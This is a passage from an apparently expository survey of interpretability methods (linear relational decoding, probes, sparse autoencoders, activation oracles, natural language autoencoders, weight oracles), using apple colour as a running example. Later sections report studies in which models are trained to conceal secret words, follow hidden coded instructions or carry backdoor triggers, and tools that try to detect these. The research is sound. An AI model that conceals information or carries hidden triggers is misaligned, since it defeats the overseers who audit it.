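The edit succeeds if "yellow" becomes the network's top answer after $\Delta s$ is added. An exact inverse works badly because it takes any direction that $W$ shrinks to a hundredth of its size and multiplies it by 100, along with any error in it. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted only the strongest directions.

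### Fruit colours in GPT-J

The dataset covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Hernandez and colleagues report that the map recovered the answers for most subjects in 48 per cent of the relations, counting only facts that the model got right. The table compares the two relations about fruit colour with an easy relation and a hard one.

| Relation | Subjects in the dataset | Average number tested | Layer read | Faithfulness | Causality |
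|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, outside colour | 30 | 11.7 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Fruit, inside colour | 36 | 10.2 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Country, capital | 24 | 16.0 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Company, CEO | 298 | 90.2 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

For outside colour, the map agreed with GPT-J on about nine fruits out of twelve. This is the closest anyone has come to reading the colour of apples from inside a language model, but the sample is small. Faithfulness varied a lot depending on which eight examples were chosen (standard deviation 0.15).

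Even a perfect score would not show that the network represents apples as being either red or green. The dataset lists one colour per fruit, and the test compares only the top word. If GPT-J and the map both rank "red" first for apples, "green" could rank anywhere below it. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that fruits often have several colours, and suggest comparing the whole distribution of answers in later work.

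For most relations, including fruit colour, the information is in a form that a linear map can use only after several layers have processed it. When Hernandez and colleagues built the map from the subject's row in the embedding table instead, faithfulness was much lower. But the raw embedding was the best place to read the gender of first names and the years in which presidents won election. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise found that, in real models, much of the information about a subject built up on the way through the network.

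However, faithfulness was about the same when the prompt contained only the subject and not the relation. So once someone has the map, they can run "apple" through the first few layers of GPT-J and read off a colour without asking about colour or running the remaining layers.

Getting the map takes much more. Each of the eight prompts listed the other seven subjects with their answers, to show what kind of answer was needed. For fruit, an inspector would have to type in the colours of eight fruits, run the whole network on each prompt, and calculate derivatives back from the output. The eight fruits don't have to include apples, so the inspector can look up an apple's colour without supplying it. But the inspector must already have thought of colour, and still has to query the network about other fruits, such as cherries.

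### Why some relations decode better than others

GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried each matched at most 6 per cent of those answers. They suggest that relations with hundreds of possible answers need a more complicated computation, perhaps over several layers.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the explanation has more to do with the subject. On their account, whether a simple map can pick out an answer depends on whether the model already represents that answer when it processes the subject, as it might for a country's capital but not for the name of a person's father. To test this, they used a prompt that mentions no relation, "{} is known for", and filled in subjects of one type, such as countries. They averaged the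 Jacobians for eight of them, applied the result to other countries, and checked how highly it ranked the answer the model would give to a specific question, such as what the capital is.

Across 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own linear map. For the other six models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In three of the seven models, multiplying the subject's activation by the unembedding matrix predicted faithfulness better, though only barely in one of them. The general idea therefore has more support than this particular method. The method also works poorly at the extremes. For example, a map for the gender of names is faithful although names aren't known for their gender, probably because there are only two answers to choose from. Within a single relation, the ranking only weakly predicted which facts the map would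 get right, with a median correlation of 0.235.

Fruit colour was not among the 28 relations, which all concerned named things such as people, countries and companies. If the explanation holds, how easily "red" can be decoded from "apple" should depend on how strongly apples suggest redness before anyone mentions colour. Green apples may be less prominent in the activation even if the network can describe them when asked.

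Rohweder and colleagues tested what the two parts of the formula do, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They built one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map got 12 capitals right. It still got 12 right when they kept its $b$ but replaced its $\beta W s$ with the same term from the largest-city map. With $b$ alone, it got none. The constant $b$ seems to specify the question, while $\beta W s$ supplies facts about the country that can answer either question.

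In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) found something similar for colour. When they tested Llama-7B on the colours of things in languages other than English, the full map matched the model 70 per cent of the time. Without $b$, it matched 19 per cent of the time, and adding $b$ to the unmodified activation matched 45 per cent of the time. But for plurals, $Ws$ alone did nearly as well as the full map.

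Adding the same vector $b$ for every object may reveal each object's colour by raising the scores of all colour words. Suppose the activation at "apple" gives "pie" a score of 0.9, "red" 0.6 and "green" 0.4. If $b$ adds 1 to every colour word, "red" rises to 1.6 and "green" to 1.4, while "pie" stays at 0.9. Nothing in $b$ is specific to apples, but adding it moves the colours above the other words associated with apples. On this account the network would store an apple's properties together and select among them according to the question, as the small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues did.

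In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), Valer, Gresele and colleagues used a stricter test, training a linear map to reproduce the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers, not just its top choice. For apples, such a map would have to recover, say, 60 per cent red, 35 per cent green and 5 per cent yellow, as the probabilistic reading of "red or green" requires. Their questions were about sentences, such as whether one was in the past, present or future tense. For tense, the map's probabilities were close to those of Llama-3.1-8B (an average divergence of 0.02, where 0 is a perfect match) but further from those of Gemma-2-2B (0.23). The results also depended on the layer and, to varying degrees, on the wording of the question.

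Valer and colleagues point out that if a network gave every fruit the same 60, 35 and 5 per cent, a map could score perfectly on this test by outputting those figures for every fruit. They therefore measure how much the model's answers vary between inputs. They also found that Llama was bad at recognising subjective statements, yet a linear map could still recover its mistaken answers from its middle layers, so this method decodes the network's answer, which may be false.

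### How a probe can find what the network ignores

The map that Valer and colleagues trained is a kind of probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one for "can be green", an inspector would run the network on many nouns, record the activation $h$ at each noun and label it 1 for things that can be green and 0 for the rest. The usual linear probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + c)}},$$

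and training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $c$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the green things and close to 0 for the others. The inspector then tries it on nouns that it did not see in training, including "apple".

High accuracy on the training nouns means little, because a linear probe in a space of 4,096 dimensions can usually separate up to 4,097 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by taking $W$ and $b$ from the network's derivatives instead of training a classifier.

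A control task measures how much of a probe's success could come from this flexibility. The researcher shuffles the labels, trains the same probe again and subtracts the new score from the original to get the probe's selectivity. If a probe scores 0.80 with the real labels and 0.05 with shuffled ones, its selectivity is 0.75, and memorisation explains little of its performance.

A selective probe can still detect the wrong property. For example, if most of the green things in the training list are plants, the probe may learn to detect plants. It would then classify apples as green even if the activation contained no information about their colour. Shuffling the labels would not expose this, because shuffling also breaks the link between green and plants. A better test would include green things that aren't plants and plants that aren't green.

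The network may also never use the information that a probe finds. For example, an activation might contain two numbers that are both high for green things, while later layers read only the second. A probe could predict green perfectly from the first number, but changing that number would have no effect on the network's output. Researchers therefore add interventions, such as the causality test. GPT-J does respond to the directions that the map identifies for fruit colour. The edits that Hernandez and colleagues calculated changed its top answer as intended 83 per cent of the time for a fruit's outside colour and 93 per cent for its inside colour.

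A weakness of this type of intervention is that an edit can succeed even where the map is a poor model of what the network does. This happened often, since causality averaged 0.81 over all 47 relations and faithfulness only 0.59. Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that the linear approximation is still good enough for editing. But they chose the layer and the number of directions that gave the best causality for each relation, which probably raised the scores. Hase and colleagues' work on fact editing also showed that an edit can change an answer at a place where the network does not normally store it.

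### Colour words and the colours people see

A network could link "apple" to "red" and "green" without representing how the two colours relate. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people perceive colours.

They compared BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models from 2018 to 2020, with CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look. Its three axes run from dark to light, from green to red, and from blue to yellow. They placed words in this space using a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. The position of "red" is the average of all the samples that people called red. For each model, they put each colour word into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations.

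One comparison needs no probe. For the 18 most common colour words, Abdou and colleagues calculated how similar each pair was in the model and in CIELAB, then measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed in order. In CIELAB, they defined the similarity of two colours at distance $d$ as

$$e^{-0.001\,d^2}.$$

At a distance of 10 this gives 0.90, at 50 it gives 0.08, and at 100 almost nothing, because beyond a certain distance colours look entirely different. The agreement was modest but statistically significant, at best 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA, on a scale where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect match.

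They also trained a linear probe to predict a colour sample's CIELAB coordinates from the activations for the words people used for it. As a control, they gave each sample the coordinates of another sample chosen at random, and repeated this ten times. The best selectivity was 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, so the activations carry information about how colours look.

Much of that information is available without a transformer. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, reached 0.23 on the similarity test and 0.72 on the probe. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the probe. The way people write about colour therefore provides enough information to arrange colour words roughly as people see the colours. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death",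 fitted less well.

The similarity score also depended on the input. Averaged over BERT's layers, it fell to almost zero when Abdou and colleagues gave the model a colour word on its own. They think this is because such models have probably never seen a colour word in isolation. Someone who ran only "red" through BERT might wrongly conclude that it had no such structure.

None of this connects colours to apples. Later studies such as Xia and Kalita's link things to their colours, but they test which colour word ranks first. Combining the two approaches would not be straightforward, because a linear map that averaged red apples at +60 on CIELAB's green–red axis with green ones at −60 would place apples at 0, which is neither red nor green. To represent apples as red or green, the two colours have to be kept separate, as they are in a list of scores for words.

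### Estimating what a network knows about a subject

The methods described so far detect one property at a time. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to measure a model's overall knowledge of a subject. Their probe, KEEN, takes the activations at the last token of the subject's name in the prompt "This document describes [subject]", averaged over three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up the model. From this average, it predicts the proportion of common questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly.

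To train and test KEEN, Gottesman and Geva asked the models about five questions on each of 3,472 subjects. They used 65 per cent of the subjects for training, 15 per cent for development and 20 per cent for testing. The correlation between KEEN's predictions and the models' actual accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68 in six models, including GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2 13B. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of fame, had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.25 to 0.32. When they trained KEEN to predict the proportion of true claims in biographies that a model wrote, the correlation was 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and up to 0.77 for Pythia 12B.

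These predictions are useful, but even a correlation of 0.68 accounts for less than half of the variation between subjects. KEEN also can't identify which facts a network has learned. It might estimate that a network would answer 55 per cent of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not whether it could name the military academy he attended. A high score for apples would make it more likely that the network had learned their colours, but wouldn't show which colours it had learned. Applying KEEN to apples would also go beyond its tests, which covered named entities. KEEN can score a new subject without querying the network about it, but its training scores come from thousands of behavioural queries about other subjects.

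Gottesman and Geva also checked whether KEEN would detect new knowledge. They trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one at a time. On average, the proportion of correct answers about the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. The model got worse at answering questions about other subjects, but their KEEN scores hardly changed.

This could have been a failure of the probe, so they looked more closely at 85 of those other subjects. The model's accuracy on them had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49. They took the subject's activations from a middle layer of the retrained model and inserted them just before the end, skipping most of the later layers. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost back to its original level. The information was still in the activations, but the later layers were keeping it out of the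 answers, so someone who only asked questions would have wrongly concluded that the model had forgotten it.

### Facts that don't reach the output

A prompt can also keep a network from outputting a fact that its activations encode. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first for only 2 per cent of 11,891 prompts. When they applied their linear map for the relation to the activation at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first for 54 per cent. Similarly, an inspector might find "red" in the activation at "apple" while the network continued a story about blue apples.

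In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much more a model knows than it expresses when nothing in the prompt misleads it. To apply the same definition of knowledge to activations and outputs, they collected correct and incorrect answers to each question, scored every answer, and defined knowledge as the proportion of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Suppose the question is what colour apples can be, and the scores are 0.9 for "red", 0.5 for "blue", 0.3 for "green" and 0.1 for "purple". "Red" scores higher than both wrong answers, but "green" scores higher than only "purple", so the model's knowledge is 3 out of 4.

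The scores can be external, taken from the model's output, or internal, taken from its activations. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For the internal score, they ran the question and answer through the model and applied a linear probe to the activations. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal score does better than any external one.

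One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave the following scores.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
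| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40 per cent on average. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B, which was relatively good at recognising correct answers when asked.

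For 7.2 per cent of the questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the listed correct answer a probability below 1 per cent, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Even very persistent questioning would suggest that the model lacked these answers.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers but did not train the three external scores. A classifier that learned to combine the model's output probabilities might have closed some of the gap. They define hidden knowledge as requiring the internal score to beat every possible external score, but they could test only a few. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been on the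 list.

An inspector using this method would have to enter "green" as a candidate colour for apples and run the network on it before the probe could score it. The method can show that a network ranks "green" above "blue" even when its output doesn't, but it can only compare colours that the inspector or the network has already proposed.

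## Finding concepts nobody specified in advance

A probe can find only the concepts its maker chose to look for. To find concepts without choosing them first, researchers search a network's activations for recurring patterns, then work out what each pattern means. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long learned list.

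### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

Let $h$ be an activation, such as the vector at "apple" halfway through a language model. The sparse autoencoder computes a strength $z_i$ for every feature and then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b),\qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

The function $f$ sets negative numbers to zero, each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. A few thousand numbers go in. Perhaps 100,000 strengths come out, nearly all of them zero. Training uses activations from a large body of text and tries to minimise

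$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and a larger $\lambda$ gives shorter lists. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features, a rule called TopK.

Suppose three features stand for apple, red and green, with directions at right angles, and the activation is 0.9 apple + 0.4 red + 0.05 green. Let $\lambda$ be 0.1. Using all three features gives no error and a penalty of 0.135. Leaving out green adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.130, so the total falls to 0.1325. Leaving out red as well would raise the total to about 0.25. The autoencoder therefore does best to list only apple and red. Green disappears here because the method favours short lists, whereas in the crowded fruit memory it disappeared because of interference.

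The features start as numbered directions without names. Researchers usually name them from the passages that activate them most strongly, as they do with a transcoder's features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes naming as the slowest and least reliable stage. To check a label, researchers usually test whether it predicts how strongly the feature activates in other text. If the strongest passages all mention red apples, for example, the label could be "apple" or "red fruit", and only passages about green apples or cherries would show which is right. Both the list of features and their names therefore depend on recorded runs of the model, but nobody has to read its answers.

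In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that the method could run on a large model by applying it to the company's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. Researchers later studied whether the features belong to the model or to the particular autoencoder.

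### Different lists from the same network

If the features were the network's own units, training a second sparse autoencoder on the same activations should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Autoencoders that used a penalty like the one above were more stable than those that used TopK. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a list of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

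The disagreement may matter less than the 30 per cent figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature how likely a similar one was to reappear in another training run. The stable features contributed most to rebuilding activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. As a group, though, they reflected structure that recurred across runs. Suppose the activations for colour words lie in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with a red direction and a green one, and another with an orange direction and a blue-green one. Both could rebuild the same vectors, but only the first would list "red" and "green" as features. An inspector who finds "green" among the features of "apple" should therefore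 train the autoencoder again and check whether that feature reappears.

The features may not be basic units either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Many features broke down into combinations of features from a smaller autoencoder. For instance, a large autoencoder might have a single feature for "Granny Smith", while a smaller one would combine its features for apple, green and sour. They also transferred features between autoencoders of different sizes and found that the autoencoders' lists of features were incomplete. They recommend choosing whatever size suits the task, so the inspector partly decides whether apple and green appear as one concept or two.

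A feature can also have unexpected gaps. Anything red has a colour, so a passage about something red should activate both a "red" feature and a "colour" feature. If each has a strength of 1 and their directions are at right angles, the total strength, which training penalises, is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a strength of 1.41. Training therefore favours a "red" feature that includes colour and a "colour" feature that doesn't activate for red. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this effect, called absorption, lowers the penalty without harming the reconstruction whenever one concept implies another in this way. *SAEBench* (2025) describes how a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent. Similarly, if a "fruit" feature doesn't activate for "apple", that is poor evidence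 that the network doesn't represent apples as fruit.

A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for some of a network's concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Similar investigations had earlier succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training text included those documents. Apples and colours are common enough in ordinary text to avoid this problem, but a belief that nobody suspects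 the network of holding may well concern something rarer.

### From a list of concepts to a proposition

Even a perfect list containing "apple", "red" and "green" would not be a proposition, because a sum of feature vectors does not record which colour goes with which object. The missing information, which connects a property to the thing that has it, is called binding.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt tried to recover this information in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). From the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method aims to extract the propositions that Greg works as a nurse and Laura works as a physicist. Ordinary probes first identify the names and occupations in the activations at each word. The method then pairs names with occupations by comparing those activations within a binding subspace, a small set of directions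 in which words that belong together have similar vectors.

Suppose the text is "The apple is green and the cherry is red", and the binding subspace has two dimensions. The vectors might be (1, 0) for "apple", (0.9, 0.1) for "green", (0, 1) for "cherry" and (0.2, 0.8) for "red". The dot product of "apple" with "green" is 0.9 and with "red" is 0.2, so the method binds the apple to green. The dot product of "cherry" with "red" is 0.8 and with "green" is 0.1, so it binds the cherry to red.

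Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In some cases where the model's answer contradicted the text, for example because of a misleading instruction, the extracted propositions still agreed with the text. This is good evidence that the activations can hold bound propositions and that someone can read them without relying on the model's answer.

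This method cannot yet find the belief about apples. The probes detect kinds of things that the researchers chose in advance. They also bind only words that appear in the input, so they cannot bind "apple" to "red" or "green" when the prompt is just "apple". Even the pairs apple–red and apple–green would not show which sense of "red or green" the network represents. Determining that would also require a representation of "or", "some" or "every".

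### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Because a sentence can express alternatives with "or", some researchers train a language model to write sentences describing activations. It receives vectors from the inspected model in place of some of its input words, along with a question about those vectors. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 and called it LatentQA.

Researchers need activations with known answers to train a describer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that LatentQA gets them by using a control prompt to give the inspected model some attribute, such as speaking like a pirate. The researchers record the model's activations during a conversation and train the describer to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

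Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two kinds of training data. One consists of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The other asks the describer to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations, which requires no human labels. The full set had about a million examples. To insert an activation $v$ at a placeholder with activation $g$, they used

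$$g' = g + \|g\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

so the inserted vector always has the same length as the one it joins.

They then tested these activation oracles on models that concealed information. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, the models followed a hidden instruction written in code. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On two of three such tasks, the oracle also equalled or beat the best methods that only queried the model.

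At 21 per cent accuracy, most of the oracle's answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared ways to tell good answers from bad ones on the secret-word task. Asking the oracle for a confidence score did not help. When the oracle answered freely, the best guide was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. Scoring a list of candidate words worked better still, but to write the list an inspector must already suspect what kind of concept is involved, such as a colour.

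### Telling the describer's knowledge from the network's

Suppose a describer receives the activation at "apple" and answers that apples are red or green. The describer is a language model that learned about apples from its own training text, so it only needs to recognise the word "apple" in the activation to give this answer. It would give the same answer even if the inspected model knew nothing about apple colour.

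In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared a LatentQA describer for Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the input text. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, which earlier studies had used to test describers. Each model answered 64 per cent correctly on average. When they repeated the comparison with Ministral, another model of that size, the model that saw only the text scored 68 per cent and the describer 61. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answering from the reconstructed text often worked as well as answering from the activations.

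Invented facts can separate the two sources of knowledge. Li and colleagues made up people, each with a country, a favourite board game and four other attributes, and trained the inspected model on their biographies. The describer never saw the biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with each name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in the third they invented the names and attributes outright. The table shows the proportion of correct answers about two of the attributes.

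| Facts taught to the inspected model | Country, text only | Country, describer | Board game, text only | Board game, describer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Wholly invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The describer stopped succeeding once it could no longer guess from the name. Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment by teaching the invented facts to the describer instead of the inspected model. A faithful describer should then have scored zero, but the LatentQA describer scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values, but the describer was still reporting facts that the inspected model had never learned.

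Broader training seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, in which an invented person's name gives no clue to their attributes. They applied an oracle trained on activations from the original model to a copy that had learned the invented facts. With the prompt "My name is" followed by the person's name, the oracle's accuracy in the open models rose from about 5 per cent before any training to 14 per cent with the full training data. In Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 per cent. The oracle's training did not include these facts, so some of the information must have come from the activations. But the open models answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracle failed to recover most of what they could report.

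A similar experiment could test whether a describer can read the colours of fruit. A researcher would invent 100 fruits, assign one or two colours to each at random, and train a copy of the model on text about them. A describer that had never seen the text would then try to name the colours, first from the original model's activations and then from the trained copy's. If it succeeded only with the copy, it would be reading the colours from the activations. The fruits with two colours would show whether it could recover "red or green" and not just the likelier colour. None of the experiments above tested this.

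A good result would still not prove that the describer reads the colour of real apples from activations, because it could still be guessing wherever a guess was available. Recently planted facts may also differ from facts that appeared thousands of times in a model's original training. Narrow training can leave traces that are unusually easy to read, so Karvonen and colleagues mixed the data for some of their secrets with 90 per cent general conversation. The models' knowledge of the invented people was also fragile, since models that answered open questions correctly did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

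### Descriptions without a question

A question about colour tells the describer what sort of answer to give. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with natural language autoencoders, which have two parts. The first, a language model $V$, writes a short English description of an activation. The second, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that reduce the error

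$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2.$$

Nobody specifies which concepts the first part should describe. If its description of "apple" included "red and green" because that helped rebuild the vector, the method would have found the colours without anyone suggesting them.

To get readable English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. After the main training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. The method has also revealed things nobody had asked about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested the model had taken the writer for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

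The details in these descriptions are less reliable than the themes. One description correctly identified a text as concerning Korean historical records but named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were about equally common throughout training. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased during training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. They reduced the increase by training the describer to capture the whole range of activations that fit a description.

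*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a reason to expect these errors. Training rewards a description for fitting its own activation, but not for ruling out false alternatives. Denamganaï used the part of one such autoencoder that rebuilds activations to compare descriptions. It ranked the original description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the original description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60 per cent of the time, which could be chance in a sample of 35. For example, this test would easily tell a description of "apple" from a description of "Napoleon", but might struggle to tell "apples are red or green" from "apples are red or blue".

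The describer's own knowledge is still a confound. In the experiment with the made-up Oxford study, the descriptions sometimes named the study, although it appeared nowhere in the autoencoder's training text. But the describer had started as a copy of the inspected model, so its weights already contained the study. The finding is still useful to someone auditing the model, since the copy's knowledge came from the model. It is weaker evidence about the activation, because the copy may have supplied the name from memory, much as it would when answering a question. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a cleaner design. It found that an autoencoder trained for the original model rebuilds the activations of lightly retrained versions almost as well, so researchers could train the describer first and then plant a fact in the model.

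### Describing changes in the weights

All these describers need an activation, so the model must first be run and the activation recorded. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead trained models to describe how further training had changed their weights. They made 4,760 altered copies of a model, each with a different hidden topic. One copy, for example, wrote about basketball whenever a message began with a certain code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of the copies, so that a copy with the adapter attached would name its own topic when asked what it had learned.

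On the other 100 copies, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Without the adapter, the copies' answers to the same question averaged 1.21. Because the topics differed from copy to copy, the original model's general knowledge could not have supplied the answers, which removes the confound that Li and colleagues identified. But the adapter failed to find the code that triggered the behaviour in all 100 attempts on each of five models. An adapter trained to name topics also scored only 1.25 when summarising news stories that a model had learned, while one trained on news stories scored 4.22.

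These reports describe a change in the weights, but getting one requires a behavioural query, since someone has to ask the altered model a question and read its answer. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter reads the weights or the activations they produce. The method could perhaps report that further training had taught a network that apples are blue, but it cannot yet report what the original network had learned about apples, because there is no earlier version to compare that network with.

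In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) inspect networks without running them. Besides the language models that simulate a network from its weights, they trained one to answer questions about defects, such as whether a network has neurons that never activate. This model could also detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer, although it had seen none in training. Given one network with a common type of backdoor and one without, it would rate the backdoored one as more suspicious 93 per cent of the time. However, the networks had only about 2,000 weights, and the model chose its answers from a short fixed list. Those answers described the condition of the weights, not what the network had learned about the world.

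Naming what a network has learned reintroduces the confound. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested whether a general-purpose language model could interpret a network's weights without special training, and found that the names the model gave to the network's categories came largely from its familiarity with public datasets. Similarly, a language model that found one item linked to two others in a network trained on fruit might call them "apple", "red" and "green" based on its prior knowledge of fruit.

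## What asking the network shows and what it misses

None of the methods described so far has recovered "apples are red or green" from inside a network, but a current language model usually writes something like it when asked what colour apples are. That answer alone is weak evidence, because a network could produce it without having learned much about apples. A better test uses several questions, each ruling out another explanation for the answers.

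### A test for apple colour

The test can begin by asking the network, "What colour are apples?" The question should not offer "red or green" as options, since the network could then take its answer from the question. If the network answers "Red or green", it has some link between apples and colours, unless it gives that answer for every fruit. The tester should therefore also ask about bananas, limes and an invented fruit, such as the dravin. If the network also says dravins are red or green, its answer about apples may be a default guess.

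Models can fall back on default answers. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026), two Qwen models kept answering "warm" when they had to choose one of four labels for a colour bias. They scored 25 per cent, the same as random guessing, while GPT-5.4 got every item right. The study suggests that the Qwen models favoured "warm" because words for warm colours are common in text.

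Next, the tester looks at the probabilities of colour words after "Most apples are". Suppose the network gives "red" 6 per cent, "green" 3.5 per cent and "yellow" 0.5 per cent, and the rest goes to words that aren't colours. Red then has 60 per cent of the probability given to colour words, green 35 and yellow 5. Green's share rules out a network that has memorised the phrase "red or green" but never links apples to green outside it. If "yellow" is the most likely colour after "Most bananas are", the network doesn't simply favour "red" everywhere.

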